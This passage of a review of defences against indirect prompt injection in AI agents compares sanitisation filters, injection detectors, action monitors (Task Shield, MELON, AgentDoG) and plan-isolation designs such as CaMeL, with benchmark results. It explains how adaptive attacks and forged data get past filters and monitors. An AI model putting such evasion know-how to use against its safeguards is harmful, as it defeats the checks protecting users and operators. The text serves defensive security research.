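However, the scenarios are not a random sample, and an attacker will look for cases the developer did not test. OpenAI made a similar point about its own alignment tests in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The strength of the attacker a developer tests with matters as much as the number of attempts. In a November 2025 post on browser use, Anthropic described an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Such a test is less informative about attackers who find new techniques, as some participants in public competitions do.

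Tests that type injections directly into a chat are a poor measure of how exposed agents are. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks through the chat but a higher one against attacks through tools and outside content. A customer would learn almost nothing about which agent is safer by comparing OpenAI's chat figure with Anthropic's computer-use figure.

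The deployed product can also differ from the model that the developer tested. OpenAI says it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use in its public deployment of GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring might also stop some actions that an injection causes, but a test of the model alone would not measure this. Customers can lose protection by connecting tools that were not in the developer's test or by turning off approval requests.

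Published figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its strongest public model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), five months after the card that reported Fable 5's 0.41%. Neither a customer relying on that figure nor an attacker who had practised on the older model could assume that the old result still held.

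## Can the environment be cleaned before the agent acts on it?

The firm in the invoice example cannot stop strangers from uploading documents, but it can remove or mark suspect text before the assistant reads it. Security researchers call this sanitisation. It leaves the agent's model unchanged, so an operator can add it to an agent already in use.

### Marking outside text and repeating the request

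Marking tries to supply the boundary between instructions and data that a language model's input lacks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing between the symbols.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words of the outside text.
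- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

Delimiters, datamarking and encoding all rely on the model treating marked text as data. Hines and colleagues tested them on 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized the documents, delimiters roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tests, but GPT-3.5-Turbo made many more mistakes when it had to decode its input. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters, partly because an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily defeat them.

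Google DeepMind tested similar defences against much stronger attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three search methods to find injections that would make Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number through a calendar tool. They ran each search once on the undefended model and once with the defence in place. The table shows the highest ASR any method reached against each defence.

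| Defence | Injections developed without the defence | Injections developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections added to the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting (a form of datamarking) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Warning placed after the outside text | 5.8% | 10.8% |

One method's attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from 18.0% to 82.4% when the search ran against the defence. But another method had already reached 75.2% without adapting, so a developer could have found the weakness by trying a second kind of attack. The filter for unnatural text did better against injections developed to beat it than against injections developed without it. Because the latter still got past the filter, Shi, Lin and colleagues suspect that it gave the search poor feedback.

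The warning worked best, but it told the model never to reveal private information, which would also stop a user who wanted to share some. Its position in the prompt probably helped. In tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a description of prompt injection in the system prompt left the attack success rate at about 98%. The same description placed after the email cut it to 63%, and a version with one example of correct behaviour cut it to 20%. But placing this material after the email also made the model's summaries of ordinary emails worse.

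A result for one model may not hold for another. Spotlighting kept the attack success rate at 3% or less on Gemini 1.5 Flash, although on a different task. Shi, Lin and colleagues found that its marks worked mainly by breaking up the injection's words, not by showing the model where the text came from. If so, a newer model that reads broken-up words more easily could lose the protection.

Repeating the user's request, also called prompt sandwiching, is based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the agent. *RAISED* (2026) describes the AgentDojo version, in which the software restates the task after every tool result. This needs no training but lengthens the input. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that repeating the request helps agents finish their tasks in some settings but still lets many attacks through, and describes it as insufficient when the injection looks relevant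 to the task. For example, repeating the bookkeeper's request to pay whatever has come in would not stop the agent from paying a thief whose document looks like an invoice.

### Detecting injections and removing them

A detector classifies each tool result as clean or contaminated, and the operator's software withholds the contaminated ones. A stripping defence removes only the suspect passage, so the agent can still use the rest. Both depend on the injection being recognisably different from the content around it.

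*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as a guard. The guard model reads each tool result before the agent does, decides whether it contains an injection, and copies out the offending passage. Software then finds that passage in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.

PromptArmor was compared with other defences on AgentDojo, using an agent built on GPT-4.1. For the attack success rate, an attack counts as successful if any of four fixed injections works.

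| Defence | Clean results flagged | Injections missed | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| Delimiters | – | – | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Repeating the request | – | – | 29.9% | 76.4% |
| DeBERTa, a small trained classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| DataSentinel, a trained detector | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
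| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

DeBERTa stopped about two thirds of the attacks but more than halved the agent's useful work. A modest false-alarm rate adds up because an agent reads many results in one task. If false alarms are independent, DeBERTa's 28.4% rate gives about a 49% chance of at least one within two results. Even PromptArmor's 0.56% rate gives about a 42% chance over 97 results, roughly the length of a typical OpenART task. These figures overstate the problem if false alarms cluster on certain kinds of content, and a wrongly deleted sentence may not matter to the task. But an operator who measures false alarms only on short tasks will underestimate their effect on longer ones.

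The false-positive rate also depends on what the agent reads. A classifier that Shi, Lin and colleagues tested flagged 31% of harmless emails with one Gemini model and 82% with another. The classifier came from work on detecting unsafe content, and the harmless emails were spam, which probably resembled what it had learned to flag.

Operators can make false alarms less disruptive by screening in two stages. A fast detector screens every result, and only those it flags go to a slower check, so a false alarm leads to one extra check instead of a failed task. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens tool results in many of its products with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

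The same paper points out that researchers usually test these probes against harmless examples from other moments in the attacked runs, so a probe can score well by learning what stage the conversation has reached. A fairer test compares each attack with the same moment in a clean run and includes harmless text formatted like an attack.

PromptArmor needs a fairly capable guard model. With Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model Shi, Zhu and colleagues tried, the defence flagged 63% of clean results. When they turned on the model's reasoning, the defence missed 76% of the injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors.

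They also ran AgentVigil's search against an agent defended by PromptArmor. The five best injections had a combined attack success rate of 0.3%. On the undefended agent, these injections succeeded in only 37.0% of cases, compared with 70.5% for injections developed without the defence. The search had produced weaker attacks, so the 0.3% rate is limited evidence that PromptArmor resists adaptive attacks.

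*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptArmor and six other defences with an attacking model trained against each defended target. Like AutoInject, PISmith has to keep learning when nearly every attempt fails, so it encourages variety while successes are rare and gives extra weight to each success. Its injections succeeded 92% of the time against PromptArmor, the same rate as with no defence. A fixed attack succeeded against PromptArmor 58% of the time.

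DataFilter and DataSentinel resisted PISmith best, but the attack still succeeded 49% of the time against DataFilter and 52% against DataSentinel. The defences also reduced utility when there was no attack, from 74% to 63% with DataFilter and 55% with DataSentinel. Yin and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot combine high utility with resistance to adaptive attacks. Their evidence comes from a small target model, Qwen3-4B, on question answering, summarizing and similar tasks without tools, so it does not show how often the same defences would fail in a stronger agent.

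### Checking sources and expected content

Some newer defences filter tool results by what they should contain instead of looking for attacks. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes extracting only the data the agent needs, in the format it expects, and discarding the rest. For example, if the agent needs an account number, a paragraph of instructions is discarded because it does not fit the expected format.

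*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) also checks who supplied each piece of information. For example, a food-delivery service might calculate each restaurant's rating itself but let the merchant write the tags. A dishonest merchant could use the tags to claim a higher rating. An agent looking for the top-rated restaurant might then order from the wrong one, even though the tags contain no commands. Kariyappa and colleagues call this state corruption, because the agent acts sensibly on a false picture of its environment.

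In their threat model, the attacker controls one component f of a tool result o, such as a product tag or an email, and replaces its content with p:

õ = o[f ← p]

The attacker cannot change anything else, including the rest of the result, the user's request and the tools. The component must also be one that an outsider could plausibly write. PIPES then screens the altered result õ in four steps:

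1. Software divides the result into units, such as fields, emails or reviews, and records the best available evidence of who wrote each one.
2. In structured results, values with a fixed format, such as numbers, go through an automatic check and then serve as reference facts.
3. A language model checks whether each remaining unit contains the kind of information expected there, and whether it contradicts a more trusted source.
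4. Software deletes every unit that fails either check and passes the rest to the agent.

The merchant's tag fails both checks because it doesn't describe the merchant's own products, as tags should, and it contradicts the service's rating. Text doesn't fail just because it comes from an untrusted source. If it did, an agent would lose nearly everything outsiders write.

For tools with stable fields, PIPES uses written rules about what each field may contain. An email or web page can contain almost anything, so PIPES uses the agent's trajectory to determine what content to expect. If the agent has opened an inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, an unrelated request from another sender fails the check.

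Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method on 195 attack cases, 135 from VitaBench (deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings) and 60 from AgentDyn. The attacker was a language model that could revise its text up to ten times per case. It had access to the agent's reasoning, the defence's reasoning and verdicts, and any written rules PIPES used for the field. The table shows averages across the three parts of each benchmark.

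| Agent's model and benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR, PromptArmor | ASR, PIPES | Utility, no defence | Utility, PIPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, VitaBench | 89.4% | 19.1% | 2.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, AgentDyn | 80.0% | 48.3% | 1.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, VitaBench | 36.5% | 14.8% | 2.2% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AgentDyn | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

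On Gemma, the percentages correspond to 167 successful attacks without a defence and 4 with PIPES. The small gains in utility are probably due to chance, since each part of AgentDyn has only 20 tasks, so one task changes its score by five points. There is no sign that PIPES seriously disrupts ordinary work, though it adds the time and expense of an extra model call when it screens a result.

These utility figures come from runs without an attack, so they do not measure what happens when an injection sits inside a document the task needs. Because PIPES deletes the whole unit, the agent could lose the genuine information along with the false.

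The attacker also had only ten attempts and used Gemma 4 31B, the same model that did the screening. A more capable attacking model might do better, as it did in Hofer and colleagues' experiments. Each attack changed only one component, whereas OpenART's attacker can coordinate changes to several.

The choice of cases matters more, because Kariyappa and colleagues excluded from the VitaBench attacks any case in which an ordinary value allowed in the field could reasonably have caused the harmful action. This kept the test focused on text that goes beyond its field's purpose, but it left out the false facts that PIPES is least able to catch. They acknowledge that a false value can pass PIPES if it is of the expected kind, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted.

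### Why adaptive attacks sometimes gain so little

*IterInject* reports much smaller gains from adaptive attacks. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 510 AgentDojo cases with the suite's optional defences. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of attack.

| Defence | Fixed prompts | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |
| Detector | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
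| Repeating the request | 12.7% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Delimiters | 15.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

IterInject beat the fixed prompts by 14.9 points with no defence but by only 0.8 points, or about four cases, with the detector. Taken alone, this suggests that a simple detector stops nearly all attacks, adaptive or not, whereas Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past detectors most of the time. PISmith also raised the attack success rate against one detector, PIGuard, from 22% with a fixed attack to 82%. These results can all be correct, because the attackers worked under very different conditions.

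The first difference is the attacker's effort. IterInject used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to rewrite the injections for up to seven rounds per case. PISmith's attacker made 15,000 training queries to the target. Each search that beat Spotlighting on Gemini used about 1,000 to 25,000 queries to find one reusable injection.

The attackers also differed in how far they could adapt to the defence. *IterInject* reports testing whether optimised injections "remain effective" with the defences on, which suggests that the search ran without them. If so, the rewriting made the injections more persuasive but did not help them evade a detector. PISmith trained against each defended target, so every success provided feedback on what the defence missed.

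Rich feedback can partly make up for a small number of attempts. The attacker in the PIPES tests had at most ten attempts, but it could read the defence's reasoning, and it beat PromptArmor in 48.3% of the AgentDyn cases on Gemma. The same kind of attacker succeeded in only 6.7% of cases on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the agent's resistance also matters.

IterInject's figures are therefore reasonable estimates for an attacker with little time and no chance to practise against the defence, but they are not an upper limit. An invoice thief who uploads one document a week works under conditions closer to IterInject's than to PISmith's, unless the thief can run a copy of the firm's assistant and its filter.

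Errors in the test software can distort such comparisons too. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a defect that lost 91% of the injections before the agent saw them, while the software still counted each as an attack. Any defence tested this way would look effective. Another error counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the right tool, even with the wrong details, which gave an ASR of 21.7% instead of the true 1.2%.

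### What a filter cannot remove

A filter has to let through the information the task needs, even when an attacker can write it. A thief's false invoice may differ from a real one only in its account number. A filter that keeps account numbers will let the false one through, and a filter that removes them will prevent every payment. Nothing in the text shows which invoice is false, so a more capable filter reading the same text would not help. This is why the injection filter that Choi and colleagues tested flagged none of their forged data.

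The firm can catch the forgery only by checking it against information from elsewhere, such as its own record of the supplier's account. PIPES could make this check if the record were available as a trusted source. But the firm has no record for a new supplier, and an existing supplier may really have changed banks.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) combines a filter with a separate limit on the agent's actions. Its filter uses a blunter rule, removing any claim in outside data that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. This stops one common form of payment fraud but also discards legitimate notices, so someone would have to update the account another way.

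Useful instructions cause a similar problem. An agent asked to install software, for example, needs to follow the commands in the project's setup guide. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks that include such helpful instructions, reports a sharp fall in utility with every defence and attributes the very low ASR of most of them to excessive blocking. On AgentDojo, most of the defences tested with GPT-4o kept utility under attack above 50%. A defence can therefore look both safe and practical on AgentDojo because few of its tasks depend on outside instructions.

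An attacker can also target a filter that uses a language model. The guard model has to read the injection to judge it, so the injection may influence its verdict. Fixed rules avoid this risk but catch only the patterns their writers anticipated. SPILLWAY's rules, for example, include one for the standard template in the benchmark that tests it, so a good score against that template is weak evidence that the rules would catch other wording.

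### What sanitisation does achieve

Much of the injected text that security companies have found on live websites repeats the same templates, and sanitisation works well against such attacks. AgentDojo's detector blocked about 90% of the fixed attacks that had worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 blocked all of those in its test. Even if a determined attacker could beat such a filter, it is still useful against attackers who only copy existing text.

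Removing an injection also helps the agent finish the user's task. In the PromptArmor test, the defence raised utility under attack from 64.3% to 72.0%. A limit on actions can prevent a bad payment, but it cannot bring the agent back to the user's request. *SPILLWAY* justifies its filter on these grounds, since an agent that has read an injection may keep working for the attacker even when the software blocks each harmful action, and the real suppliers still do not get paid.

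## Can unsafe actions be caught or blocked after the agent is deceived?

A false invoice will sometimes get past the filter and deceive the assistant. The firm can still prevent the bad payment if something other than the assistant controls whether it reaches the bank. This could be a monitor that checks the assistant's actions and can stop them, or a restriction, set in advance, on what the assistant may do.

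### Checking each action against the user's request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, propose checking whether an action serves the user's request, not whether it looks harmful. Banking assistants routinely make payments, so a check for harmful behaviour may miss an extra one, but comparing the payment with the user's request shows that the user never asked for it.

Task Shield uses a language model to list the user's instructions, t₁ to tₘ. It then lists the instructions in every later message, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and the text that tools return. The model gives each of these instructions, e, a score between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each user instruction, and adds up the scores:

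C(e) = c(e, t₁) + … + c(e, tₘ)

If a tool call's total score is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and sends the agent a message that explains what did not fit and repeats the user's request. Preparatory steps count as contributions, so a search for free rooms scores highly when the user wants to book a meeting room.

On an agent using GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed 69.8% of user tasks under attack, up from 50.1%, which suggests that the reminders help it return to its work. Without an attack, it completed four more of the 97 tasks than the undefended agent, so false alarms did no visible harm. But Task Shield makes extra model calls for every message, and Jia and colleagues say the expense limited them to one benchmark and one family of models. They also acknowledge that an adaptive attack could fool the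 scoring model.

Attacks still succeeded most often in banking, at 6.3%. A payment to a stranger's account looks like it contributes to the bookkeeper's request to pay invoices, so its score may be above zero. Similarly, if a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, Task Shield treats its items as part of the user's task, and an item added by an attacker may look just as legitimate.

### Comparing two runs of the agent

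When an injection has taken over an agent, the agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running the model a second time at each step. The second run keeps the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it. If both runs produce the same action, the tool results probably prompted it.

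MELON keeps a list H of every tool call that the second run has proposed so far. It stops the agent if any call c that the agent is about to make closely resembles a call h on the list:

similarity(c, h) > 0.8

The list helps because the second run may pursue the attacker's goal immediately, while the real agent does some of the user's work first. Comparing only the tool calls matters more than the list does. When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's complete replies instead, the attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 17.3%, because the two runs often describe the same action in different words.

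The table shows results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with the suite's stock attack. The two studies have different baselines, so each defence is best compared with the undefended agent in its own study. The tool filter, which both studies include, removes tools that the user's task does not need.

| Study | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
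| Jia and colleagues | None | 69.1% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | Task Shield | 73.2% | 69.8% | 2.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | Tool filter | 72.2% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | 80.4% | 54.1% | 51.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | MELON | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | MELON, with the request repeated | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool filter | 66.0% | 61.2% | 6.5% |

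MELON ends the run when it detects an attack, so the user's task stays unfinished. It also roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can happen in parallel, so the added delay is small.

MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 tasks without an attack. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that the alarms were correct because such requests are dangerous. They have a point, but the nine users still didn't get their tasks done, and the bookkeeper's request to pay whatever has come in is similar to theirs.

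Across three models, 66 attacks got past MELON. In 48 of them, the attacker needed only a misleading answer to the user, not a tool call, and MELON compares only the tool calls from its two runs. A false invoice that contains no command would probably also pass, because the agent would have no reason to propose the payment in the second run, which doesn't include a request to pay anyone.

The paper's title calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a larger version with n extra runs, each with a different neutral task. If harmless actions have an average similarity μ that is below the alarm threshold θ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

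exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 extra runs, this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. A matching formula bounds the chance of missing an attack. Both formulas assume the runs make independent errors, but all the runs use the same model and read the same tool results. The formula for missed attacks also assumes that attacks produce a high average similarity, which an adaptive attacker would try to avoid. Monitors built on language models have failed under adaptive testing. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat one such monitor, MELON, in most cases.

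### Why single actions are hard to judge

In OpenART's long tasks, leaks typically came 37 actions after the agent first read altered material. Both actions look normal to a monitor that examines them separately, since the first is opening a file and the second is publishing a report the user asked for. By the time of the leak, the altered material may also have passed through the agent's own notes, so that nothing nearby looks like outside text.

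*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 cases in which harm comes only from a combination of steps. In one, an agent compresses an important document to save space, deletes the original because a compressed copy exists, and later clears out all compressed files. Each step is routine, but together they destroy the document. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the eight models tested. The attacker in these cases is the user, so the rates do not carry over to injections, but a check that examines each action separately would have the same difficulty with both.

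Li and colleagues told an agent using GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. This cut the attack success rate by up to 28.8%, but the rate stayed at 58.6% or higher.

Small false-alarm rates also add up over a long task, as they do with filters. An operator who wants fewer interruptions has to make the monitor more tolerant of each action, which makes it harder to catch harm that is spread over many steps.

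### Judging the whole trajectory

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the laboratory that later published *AgentDoG2*, describes a monitor that reads the complete trajectory and labels it safe or unsafe. A trajectory is unsafe if any step is unsafe, even when the final answer looks fine. The monitor can judge each step in the context of the others, so deleting the compressed files can count as unsafe because of what happened to the original document. The researchers trained small language models to serve as the monitor, using artificial trajectories that each had a planned risk at a known point.

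Guard models designed for chat do badly at detecting unsafe agent behavior. On ATBench, the AgentDoG researchers' own set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe ones. AgentDoG's best version caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. But its training data and ATBench came from the same generation process, though ATBench used different tools.

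The original monitor did worse on a harder test. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded ATBench to 1,000 trajectories and retested the monitor alongside newer ones. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, original 4B version | 88.9% | 61% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B version | 80.3% | 35% |
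| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B version that also learned to diagnose risks | 75.7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% |

About half of these trajectories are unsafe, but the share should be far lower in ordinary use. If 1 run in 100 were unsafe, the standard 4B version of AgentDoG 1.5 would raise about 44 false alarms for every correct one. These figures come from deliberately tricky cases, and the monitor would probably flag fewer everyday runs. Still, this evidence is too weak for a firm to let the monitor cancel payments unsupervised.

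The researchers also tried the monitor on a running agent, OpenClaw with GLM-5.1. The monitor reads the trajectory once, just before the agent sends its final reply, and can withhold that reply. In 260 attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions, the monitor reduced unsafe replies from 109 to 70, while two chat-oriented guard models stopped none. In 16 cases involving financial actions, it reduced them from 9 to 3. On a third set, the older Llama Guard 3 did slightly better, leaving 14 unsafe replies out of 35, compared with the monitor's 15. The published results for this trial do not include how many harmless replies the monitor withheld.

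Running the monitor only once, at the end of a task, keeps the delay tolerable. *AgentDoG 1.5* emphasises that the monitor starts writing its answer in under a second, but it writes several hundred tokens before giving a verdict, which takes roughly 8 to 10 seconds at the reported speeds. Running it after each of the 97 tool calls in a typical OpenART task would add at least 13 minutes.

Checking the final reply cannot undo anything the agent has already done, such as sending a payment. The trial included only cases in which stopping that reply could still prevent the harm. *AgentDoG 1.5* recommends adding checks before selected tool calls, limits on permissions and human approval for high-risk actions.

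After an incident, an operator also needs to know where it began. *AgentDoG* includes a method that measures how much each step i raised the probability of the harmful action a:

Δᵢ = log p(a | steps 1 to i) − log p(a | steps 1 to i−1)

In an example where an agent schedules an interview because of an instruction hidden in a CV, the method picks out the steps in which the agent opened the CV and received its text. This could shorten the search for the cause of a delayed failure, but the evidence is a few worked examples. The method compares each step only with what came before it, so if two edits are dangerous only in combination, it may attribute most of the failure to the later one.

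### Removing tools in advance

A tool filter works before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. In AgentDojo's version, a language model reads the user's request and selects the tools the task should need, and the software removes the rest. An injection cannot make the agent use a removed tool, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by rewriting an injection whose goal requires one.

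An attacker can still get past a tool filter by choosing a goal that needs only the remaining tools. On AgentDojo, attacks got past the filter most often in banking, where paying a supplier and paying a thief require the same tool. In that setting, 11.1% of attacks succeeded on both models that Jia and colleagues tested.

The effect on ordinary work depends heavily on the model that selects the tools. With GPT-4o, one study in the table found a small gain in completed tasks and the other found a loss of 14 points. With o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, Zhu and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 4 of the 97 user tasks.

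### Separating control from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) applies the same principle to the agent's whole plan. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models. For the bookkeeper's request, the process could look like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program, which lists the new files, extracts the payee, account number and amount from each, and calls the payment tool.
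2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads each invoice and returns those three values.
3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a payment to an account in the firm's own records and refuse one to an account from a stranger's upload.

Whereas an ordinary agent's next action depends on everything in its history, the program P in CaMeL depends only on the user's request q:

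P = Plan(q)

The observations supply values to P but cannot add steps to it. If a document tells the assistant to email the firm's accounts to a stranger, the assistant does not send them, because P contains no email step. This protection comes from the structure of the software, so no model has to recognise the attack, but the request must be trustworthy and the policies correct. Ma and colleagues cite CaMeL's information tracking to explain why rewording an attack helps so little against it.

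Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a short paper from the company SentinelAI, reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Among the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models. CaMeL's second model also roughly doubles the number of model calls, and someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

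Tallam and Miller also describe two gaps in CaMeL's protection. CaMeL controls what goes into tools, not what the agent tells its user, so a summary could repeat an injected instruction and the user might follow it. Information can also leak through side effects. If a program uses a secret number to set how many times it repeats a web request, anyone who can count the requests learns the number. Tallam and Miller suggest remedies but offer little evidence that these work.

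Other designs try to keep the protection while letting the agent complete more of its tasks. Progent derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. A language model can update the list during the task, and ordinary code enforces it. DRIFT plans a sequence of actions and has a language model judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. ROPE tracks the source of each sensitive value, such as the payee of a transfer, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content and not from the user.

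On AgentDojo, Progent and ROPE reduced utility by at most 7 points, while DRIFT reduced it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. All three kept the ASR at or below 11% even on tasks where the user had left the choice of action to outside content, the tasks on which the filters did worst. This is partly because Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading in such tasks. Adaptive attacks gained more against DRIFT than against CaMeL, partly because DRIFT relies on a model's judgement.

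### What happens when the plan has to change

These designs work best when the user's request already determines the steps. *AgentDyn* notes that this is true of nearly all of AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its initial plan.

All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require the agent to revise its plan and follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks cover shopping, software projects on GitHub and everyday errands, and average 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* tested well-known defences with a fixed attack on 560 cases and found none of them ready for real use. The tool filter, CaMeL and DRIFT lost much of their utility because they depend on the initial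 plan. Progent performed poorly because it is hard to assign the right permissions when there are many tools.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test with adaptive attacks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, then the ASR of the fixed attack and of the adaptive attacks.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: ASR | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ASR |
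|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – | 36.7% | – |
| PIGuard (filter) | 25.0% | 6.6% → 14.8% | 5.0% | 6.8% → 13.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 1.7% | 8.2% → 19.1% | 1.7% | 6.4% → 8.6% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% → 7.7% | 18.3% | 2.9% → 5.9% |

With Progent, both agents completed fewer than 7% of the tasks. In the original test, agents with CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models, and no attacks succeeded either. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own test because it would need extensive new policies for each setting. CaMeL's failure to complete any tasks may therefore be due as much to missing policies as to its design, but a firm that adopted it would also have to write those policies.

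Hao Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had no obvious reason to be hard on these defences, since Li also led the work on DRIFT and PIGuard. ROPE was the only exception, stopping most attacks without a substantial loss of utility. But Ma and colleagues developed ROPE themselves, so this result needs an independent test.

### Permitted actions on false data

An agent can make a bad payment even when its plan is perfectly enforced, because setting a policy for new account numbers involves the same dilemma as filtering them. CaMeL can show that a number came from a stranger's file, but not whether the number is right.

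One safeguard is to ask a person before the agent takes some actions. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of control. An agent could read public or internal information after a basic check. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data. Payments, external emails and other irreversible actions would need stronger approval. Limiting requests matters because people who see too many start to approve them without reading.

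Confirmation also fails if the person relies on the deceived agent for information. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues tested repeated the forged facts in their requests for approval. The payment request would be safer if ordinary software filled it in with the account number, the file that number came from and whether the firm had paid that account before. Then the bookkeeper could phone the supplier on a known number.

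Pausing to ask the user can itself create a risk. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sehwag and colleagues, *ASPI*, which found that agents become much more susceptible to injections while asking for clarification of an ambiguous request.

### Making the attacker's search harder

The defences so far target what the agent reads or does. An operator could also interfere with the attacker's trial and error by limiting attempts, revealing less about each result, or detecting the search.

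A limit on attempts would affect some methods far more than others. Against GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter, the search by Ma and colleagues reached an ASR of 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. A limit would do little to stop this search because it starts from attacks that other researchers have already developed. Methods that train an attacking model need more attempts. When Ma and colleagues gave two such methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, their full published training budgets instead of a much smaller one, both did better against nearly every defence, PISmith by a wide margin. A limit is also hard to enforce if the attacker can use a new email address or account for each attempt.

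In the invoice case, the firm can keep the assistant's reasoning and the filter's scores private, but the thief will still notice when money arrives. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, extra feedback about the filter made the attacker less effective, so hiding it would not have helped the defender. For methods that depend on the agent's written reasoning, such as AdapTools, hiding that reasoning may help more.

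Stateful detection, an idea from work on image classifiers, aims to catch an attacker's search for an input that works. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier usually sends it many slightly different versions of one picture, so a stateful detector stores recent queries and raises an alarm when too many are nearly alike. None of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested works this way, and there is little direct evidence on how well stateful detection would protect agents.

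The idea may not carry over easily, because two injections can pursue the same goal in completely different words, while honest invoices from one supplier may be identical apart from the date and amount. A detector for the bookkeeper's firm might work better if it compared the intended effects of documents, for example by looking for repeated attempts to add new payee accounts. It would still miss an attacker who practises on a private copy of the assistant.

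## Does training an agent on adaptive attacks make it robust?

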